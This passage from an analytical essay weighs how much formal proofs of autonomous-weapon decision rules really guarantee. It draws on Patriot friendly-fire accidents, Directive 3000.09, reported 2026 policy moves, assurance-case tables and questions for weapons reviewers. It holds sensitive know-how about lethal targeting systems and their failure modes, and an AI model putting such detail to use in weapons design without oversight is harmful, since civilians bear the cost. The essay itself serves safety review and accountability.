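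*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) uses this accident to argue against studying components in isolation. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe, and unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. The Tornado's IFF did fail, but the conflict between the aircraft's flight path and the missile criteria was an interaction of this kind, which a proof about the decision layer alone would miss.

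#### An assumption that people already knew was false

Defenders of these proofs value them partly for making the remaining assumptions explicit. For the Patriot, one such assumption would have been that every friendly aircraft answers an IFF signal.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war and poorly in many training exercises. Anyone who knew about those exercises could have rejected the assumption as soon as they read it. But the known problem had never gained enough support for a robust fix, which puzzled the board. Writing down an assumption helps only if someone with authority acts when it turns out to be false.

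The board also described how rare real targets were. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only one for about every 20,500 sorties, but it is 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. For the same reason, a small classifier error rate is dangerous when most vehicles are civilian.

### The F/A-18

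After the Tornado accident, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the accidents for the Army.

In his account of 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post, meaning only to prepare for an engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

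A check of the rule logic could have caught this fault. The property is:

G (launch → engagement_ordered)

A simple model needs four yes-or-no facts: whether the system is in automatic mode, whether a launcher is ready, whether there is a missile track and whether anyone has ordered an engagement. That gives 16 states. The counterexample is short:

1. Automatic mode, launcher on standby, no missile track.
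2. A missile track appears.
3. The launcher becomes ready and fires, although nobody has ordered an engagement.

The checker would find this whether the missile was real or false. But a proof of the repaired logic would cover only what happens up to the launch, not an interceptor that finds a different target in flight.

The US Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, the property held and the check would have caught nothing. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details of the violations. Hawley's account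 explains the mechanism better, but the public record doesn't show which account is correct.

Such accidents still happen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

### The same information as a human operator

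Dennis and colleagues say their method helps determine whether an agent would make the same decision as a human operator "given the same information from its sensors".

Military investigators often judge people in a similar way. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 aircraft fired on US Marines in Iraq. The US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. CENTCOM found that US forces who killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, in a May 2023 strike had mistaken him for an Al Qaeda target but had complied with the law of armed conflict. If a person's reasonable mistake can be lawful, it seems unfair to demand that a machine never make one.

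The phrase "the same information" is a problem because an operator watching a camera feed sees the truck, its load and the people around it, while the decision layer receives only a label and a few other facts. Giving a person the same information would mean hiding the picture and showing them only the label "hostile vehicle" and those other facts.

The Patriot crew was close to that position. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and the IFF check had produced no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, was monitoring up to 50 tracks when it fired. A verified decision layer with the same rules and inputs would also have fired, killing the same two people, and would have passed the comparison with a human operator.

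A fairer comparison is with a person who can question the label. The British inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. But people need time, information and training to do this well. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

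### How much doubt can become a rule

Some kinds of doubt are easy to write into the rules. Arkin's governor has a certainty threshold, and a designer could also require two sensors to agree or the label to stay the same for several seconds.

This last rule might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a real missile could have hit the battery during the delay. Arkin argues that robots need not shoot first to save themselves. That argument supports waiting when nobody depends on an uncrewed weapon for protection, but it does not apply to a machine that protects people from missiles.

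It is also possible to list contradictions, such as a truck that moves at 300 kilometres per hour:

doubt = label_changed ∨ sensors_disagree ∨ impossible_speed

G (doubt → ¬fire)

A model checker can prove that the weapon never fires while "doubt" is on, but not that "doubt" comes on whenever a sensible person would hesitate. A person might notice that a "military convoy" has flowers on its bonnets and is leaving a church, and suspect a wedding. The rule stops the weapon from firing in this case only if a designer thought of weddings and the perception system can recognise one. Hawley calls algorithms "brittle" when they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

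Arkin expects better perception to reduce the need for such doubt. He points to advances in cameras, acoustic and seismic sensors, and wall-penetrating radar. He also expects machines to combine reports from many sources faster than people can. These are plausible reasons to expect improvement, but they don't show that any particular classifier is good enough. In the same article, he lists reliable discrimination between combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

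Combining sources helps only if they make different mistakes. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 accident, each report of a missile made the operators more confident in the others, although all were wrong. A rule requiring two sources to agree would have permitted the shot.

### Whether a proof makes people too confident

Noel Sharkey worries that the language of machine ethics will mislead lawmakers and military leaders. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for program names that describe what researchers hope a program does. Examples include "ethical governor" and the "guilt" in Arkin's adaptor, for which Sharkey suggests the more neutral name "weapons disabler".

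Legal scholars have given the technology too much credit in at least one case. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argued against a ban, wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. They cited only Arkin, and according to Noel Sharkey, Arkin discussed both principles but was not doing research on either. This case shows that experts can overestimate a design, but it doesn't involve a formal proof.

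Hawley provides stronger evidence about automated weapons. The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War with great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode, based on apparent success in combat rather than a proof. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley's 1992 paper had warned about such problems, and an Army investigator later told him that it had predicted what happened in 2003.

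Nobody seems to have tested whether a formal proof makes commanders or reviewers trust a weapon more than they should. The worry is reasonable, especially if a contractor describes a weapon as "proven never to attack civilians" when the proof shows only that it never attacks people it has classified as civilians. But a proof that states its assumptions prominently could also make people more cautious.

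### When the proof carries weight

The value of a proof depends partly on the kind of target, because some targets are much easier to identify than others. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, detects a radar signal and checks it against a database, which is far simpler than deciding whether a person is taking part in the fighting. But Noel Sharkey points out that the Harpy cannot detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on a school roof. A proof of its rules would therefore be worth more at sea, far from civilian ships, than in a city.

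A proof is also worth more when the rules depend on facts that engineers can measure without the classifier. Suppose tests show that the weapon's estimate of a target's position is never wrong by more than 30 metres. If the rules require the estimated position to be at least 30 metres inside the mission area, every target the weapon selects really is inside it. This is a world property, and it holds as long as the position error stays within 30 metres. Jamming or false satellite signals could cause larger errors, so the weapon would need a way to detect them. Rules that depend on the labels "hostile" and "civilian" have no equivalent safety margin.

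Engineers can test time limits against an accurate clock and protect an authorisation with a digital signature. But a valid signature shows only that the operator agreed to the attack. If the operator saw nothing except the classifier's label, the authorisation depends on the classifier too.

A verifier can measure this dependence by running the check again with the classifier's label fixed at "hostile". The properties that still hold in the real world do not depend on that label. For the toy weapon, the remaining conditions are authorisation, position, a search for protected sites and the absence of an abort. The search uses a camera and may rely on another learned component, so a cautious verifier would fix that input at "yes" as well. This leaves a weapon that fires at anything inside an area when it has permission and nobody has told it to stop. That guarantee could be valuable in an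 area that people have reliably cleared of civilians, but it would offer almost no protection in a town.

The value of a proof depends on how complicated the rules are. A lawyer can read five simple conditions in a minute, so a proof that the program applies them adds fairly little, though it can still catch timing faults. Operating modes, overrides and several launchers create combinations that people easily miss, as Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shows. But more rules can also make the weapon depend more on perception. A rule that protects wounded soldiers is simple to check, but the weapon has to recognise that a soldier is wounded. A proof therefore adds most when the complexity comes from modes, permissions, places and times, and less when it comes from what people near the target are doing.

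## Presenting the proof to a weapons reviewer

The proof goes to a reviewer, who decides whether the military may use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't prescribe a method or a kind of evidence.

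Article 36 is about use, so the reviewer needs to know what the weapon will do in the world, and a belief property answers only part of that. The review also covers weapons whose use would be prohibited in only "some" circumstances. A weapon may be lawful against radars at sea but unlawful in a town, so a reviewer can approve it with conditions. The assumptions behind a proof are good candidates for those conditions.

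### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The main one for autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires a legal review that addresses "consistency with all applicable domestic and international law". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against incoming objects, probably including a Patriot battery, are exempt from this senior approval but still need verification.

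The evidence requirement is that systems "will go through rigorous hardware and software verification and validation". Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification suits the job. Together with realistic testing and training, they must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated against an adapting enemy and is robust enough to minimise failures. The weapon must also keep its engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

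Model checking is best suited to the directive's limits. The toy weapon with five inputs has a rule about area but none about time, so an authorisation could stay in force for days. To meet the directive, its designer would have to add a clock and a rule that uses it.

The directive's passage on software changes uses terms close to those of model checking. It defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and a state transition matrix as a description of how the system can move between these states. After the initial operational tests, testers have to identify any new operating states, and changes to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational" testing. Adding the latch that makes an abort permanent increases the toy weapon's reachable states from 64 to 96. A model checker can list the new states and transitions, which would help testers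 decide what to retest.

But the directive's purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Whether such engagements occur is a world property, which the proof alone can't establish. The directive also requires only that risks be at "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It gives no number for "acceptable", so a contractor who calculates a 0.8% civilian share of engagements has no limit to compare it with. It does make an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

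Testers must also confirm that the software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. After each retraining, someone has to measure the classifier's error rates again.

Engineers can't easily find out what reviewers have accepted. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

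### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate subcommittee that the policy "absolutely needs updating". According to Military Times, he cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that.

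RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that no new version of the 2023 text had appeared by the end of September. News searches up to early December found no report of one either, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, but anyone preparing evidence should check. The White House memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying AI, due within 120 days. Officials will review these before publication, and some may be classified.

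A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish also bears on the evidence. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate such actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

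If designers applied the new idea to the toy weapon, they would delete the rule that requires an operator's authorisation and keep the one about aborts. The old proof would then no longer apply to the weapon. The weapon could fire in only two of the 32 input combinations, up from one, but the operator's silence would now count as consent, even if a jammed radio caused it.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provisions would, if enacted, write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for verification and testing. Weapons would need a way for people to intervene or end an engagement, and would have to keep records of target selection data and logic. A repository would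 collect reports of failures and near misses. The records could show whether a proof's assumptions held during an attack, and the repository could reveal errors that the classifier's tests missed.

In Geneva on 21 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, based on the Washington Post's reporting, says that in early September American and Russian diplomats removed from an earlier draft a requirement that such weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Those words could have supported a demand for verification.

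Neither the directive nor the White House memorandum mentions formal proof. Published summaries of the doctrine, the Senate provisions and the Geneva mandate don't mention it either, though the full texts might. So a contractor who submits a proof is offering one way to meet a general duty to verify, and has to explain to the reviewer what the proof contributes.

### Filing the result as an argument

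Engineers in safety-critical industries often present such evidence as an assurance case, an argument that breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the toy weapon, the large claim might be that its attacks comply with the law and the mission's orders under the conditions the reviewer has approved. That claim is true only if the rules are right, the program follows them, the inputs are accurate enough, and a person judges whatever the rules leave out.

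The table breaks these down further for the repaired toy weapon. The figures are invented, and each claim has an owner, the person or organisation responsible for its assumption:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Owner | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five formulas express the mission's orders | Legal judgement: a lawyer compares each formula with its order | The orders cover the situations the weapon will meet | Legal officer | A new order, or a situation nobody considered |
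| The controller fires only if all five inputs have the required values | Proof: a check of all 64 states | The installed program behaves like the model | Software contractor | A change to the program, or an input that changes while the program is reading the others |
| The controller is able to fire | Proof: EF fire | Real inputs can keep the required values for two ticks | System integrator | A classifier whose label changes at every tick |
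| An abort takes effect within 50 milliseconds | Test: timed trials on the real hardware | The radio link works | Communications unit | Jamming, or a signal too short for the controller to read |
| The permission comes from the operator | Test: attempts to forge a signed message | Nobody else has the key | Operating unit | A stolen key or a captured control station |
| The target is inside the mission area | Measurement: position errors of at most 30 metres, with a 30-metre margin in the rule | The satellite signals are genuine | Navigation engineers | False satellite signals |
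| At most 0.04% of civilian vehicles get two hostile labels in a row | Measurement: no failures among 7,500 civilian vehicles (95% confidence) | Vehicles, light and weather resemble those in the test | Test organisation | Retraining, a new region, dusk or enemy deception |
| No protected site is near the target | Measurement: how often the search misses a known site | The map is current and the search is recent | Intelligence staff | A new field hospital |
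| Harm to bystanders will not be excessive | Legal judgement: the operator decides before authorising the attack | The operator can see the surroundings | Commander | People who arrive after the decision |

Only two of the nine claims rest on proof. If one assumption fails, the argument no longer supports the large claim, even if the other eight are true. The next attack may still be lawful, but nobody has shown that it is.

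Some assumptions can fail together. A false satellite signal would put the target in the wrong place on the map, which undermines the claims about both the mission area and protected sites. A reviewer who treats the rows as independent will think the argument is stronger than it is.

The owner's job is to notice when an assumption fails. The owner must also have the authority to suspend the weapon's use, or direct access to someone who does, because knowing about a problem is not enough. The Patriot's identification equipment, for example, was known to be unreliable.

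The summary of the file should state the result and its condition in the same sentence, so that a reader who copies the sentence into a briefing includes the condition. For example, the summary could use the sentence "If the installed program behaves like the checked model, it fires only when all five inputs have the required values."

### Where the proof fits in certification

Certification, as Fisher and colleagues define it in their 2020 framework, is an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. They call it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can ask for different evidence about each:

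- The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as keeping an aircraft level.
- The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as those of the air.
- The principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't settle, using more general principles and priorities.

A checked decision layer belongs in the rules layer, where a model checker can compare the program directly with the rules. The framework doesn't make the other layers easier to verify. A weapon's classifier is closer to the reactions layer, because engineers have to assess it mainly by measurement. Proportionality belongs in the principles layer, which the toy weapon lacks. The weapon leaves that judgement to the operator, so a reviewer should look at what operators see and how long they have to decide.

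Someone also needs to be responsible for the boundary between layers. The classifier team may consider the code that applies the confidence threshold part of the rules, while the rules team takes its output as given. If neither team tests that code, someone could set the threshold to 0.09 instead of 0.90 without affecting the proof.

Fisher and colleagues also note that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in memory or because its software predicts that speeding will avoid a crash. An investigator should likewise be able to tell from a weapon's log whether the fault was a false label or a broken rule, so the log should record the inputs and the version of the rules as well as the shot.

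Civilian standards offer limited help. The international robotics standards committee that Fisher and colleagues describe excludes military applications, and they said in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications for checking tools. People still have to do this translation, so a reviewer should start by checking it.

### The reviewer's questions

A program that perfectly follows the wrong rule is no use, so the reviewer should settle the rule's wording before asking about the check.

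#### Which rules did the engineers formalise, and who approved the wording?

The file should list every sentence of the mission's orders with its formula or the reason it has none. A lawyer should approve the formula's meaning as well as the English sentence. For example, "the weapon stops on an abort" fits both the temporary and the permanent version of the abort rule.

A more direct test is possible for the toy weapon because it has only 32 combinations of inputs. Before seeing the formulas, the lawyer can go through them all and mark those in which the weapon may fire. If the lawyer marks two and the program allows only one, someone has misunderstood an order. For rules about sequences, such as a permanent abort, the lawyer would have to judge short timelines instead.

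A bad answer would be, "The engineering team formalised all applicable rules of engagement." It doesn't identify the rules, and the people who wrote the formulas also decided whether the formulas were right.

#### Is the checked model the fielded code?

Ideally, the contractor checks the program itself and gives the reviewer a digital fingerprint of the exact version checked, so the reviewer can confirm that the same version is installed on the weapon. If the contractor checked a separate model, the file needs evidence that the program behaves the same way as the model, including when inputs change between two instructions. The file also needs evidence that translating the source code into machine code preserved the program's behavior.

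Telling the reviewer that the model reflects the approved design does not show that it matches the weapon, because the weapon runs code and the design may have changed since approval. Whether they match is a more pressing question when the software is written with AI tools. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules in force since 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record in an evidence package which AI models they used. The same package could include a fingerprint of the checked version.

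#### Which inputs were free to change?

For the toy weapon, a good answer is that all five inputs could take any value at every tick. If the engineers restricted an input, they should explain why in plain language and say what enforces the restriction in the real weapon. The file should also state how many targets and weapons the model contains, because a proof for one vehicle doesn't automatically cover ten.

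A contractor might instead say, "We assumed realistic operator behaviour." This could mean that no operator sends an abort while permission is stored, and even the faulty first design passes under that assumption. The reviewer should ask to see the check rerun without the assumption. If the property then fails, the counterexample shows a failure that the assumption had ruled out.

#### What do the classifier's measured errors do to the outcome?

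The reviewer needs to know how many civilian vehicles the weapon would engage, and "the classifier is 98% accurate" does not give that number. In the earlier example with 1,000 vehicles, the two-label rule led to an average of 0.4 civilian engagements if the classifier's mistakes were independent, and 9.7 if half the time the second label copied the first. The contractor should report that range and say which end the measurements support.

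The calculation also needs an estimate of how many vehicles are hostile, results for each kind of light and weather, and the limits of the test sample. If nobody has measured the errors, the outcome is unknown. The reviewer can then refuse approval or restrict the weapon to places without civilians, but the restriction requires separate evidence that no civilians are there.

#### What happens when evidence is missing?

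A reviewer can ask what each input becomes when its source fails. In the toy weapon, if the classifier, navigation, search camera or operator provides nothing, that input should default to "no", so the weapon holds fire. The abort input is the exception, because if it defaults to "no" when the radio fails, the weapon is still permitted to fire.

The software may also keep the last value it received. If navigation freezes while the target is inside the mission area, the input for whether the target is inside could stay at "yes" for the rest of the flight. The contractor should state the maximum age allowed for each input and show a test in which someone disconnects its source.

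A bad answer is, "The weapon never fires if a protected site has been reported." This is the missing-evidence trap from the hospital example.

#### Which rules can change after approval, and does anyone run the check again?

Some changes do not invalidate the proof. The toy model treats "inside the mission area" as a free input, so a commander can redraw the area without changing the model. But the new area may contain a hospital or more civilian traffic, which would affect the legal judgement and the error calculation.

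Switching off a rule is different because the contractor can check every possible setting in advance. If each of the five rules has a switch, there are 32 settings, including one with every rule off. The legal officer can approve a shorter list that the software enforces. Any setting or rule outside that list should require a new check and a new signature before the weapon can use it.

A bad answer to the reviewer might be, "The weapon always obeys all active rules," because that is true even after someone has deactivated them all. Another would be that the team repeats the check once a year, even though commanders change the rules for each mission.

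Time pressure makes such shortcuts tempting. The toy check takes less than a second, but some of the robot proofs took about three days, which is too slow for an order that arrives an hour before a mission. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 instruction that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewer has the required information. The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A single deleted condition can be a material change, so the file should list in advance which changes count.

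### What a benchmark could add

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying a different way to assess autonomous weapons. Its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme doesn't build weapons or write algorithms for them.

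In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The teams are developing software that generates scenarios and varies them to make them harder. They are exploring several ethical theories, and a group advises them on ethical, legal and social questions. One of the main things they want to measure is adherence to the commander's intent.

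The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA plans to make the work and tools public, but its programme page reports no results. A reviewer can't use a benchmark as evidence until it exists and someone has shown that its scores predict behaviour in the field.

A benchmark score, unlike a proof, covers only a sample of scenarios. If a weapon handles 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure, testers can have 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 0.3% of scenarios chosen in the same way. The first toy design could pass all 1,000 despite its timing fault, which a model checker finds immediately.

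However, the benchmark could find problems that the proof misses. For example, a scenario with a crowd in the street would reveal that the toy weapon has no rule about bystanders. If the simulation includes the real classifier, the score can also reflect false labels, whereas the proof takes all labels as given. The result would still depend on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

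The score would also depend on who chose the scenarios and decided what the right action was. Open tools let outsiders examine those choices, but they also let contractors tune a weapon to the published cases. A reviewer would therefore want a score from scenarios the contractor has never seen. The reviewer would also want to see the individual failures, because a weapon that sometimes holds fire when it could lawfully attack could get the same 99% score as one that sometimes fires on a crowd.
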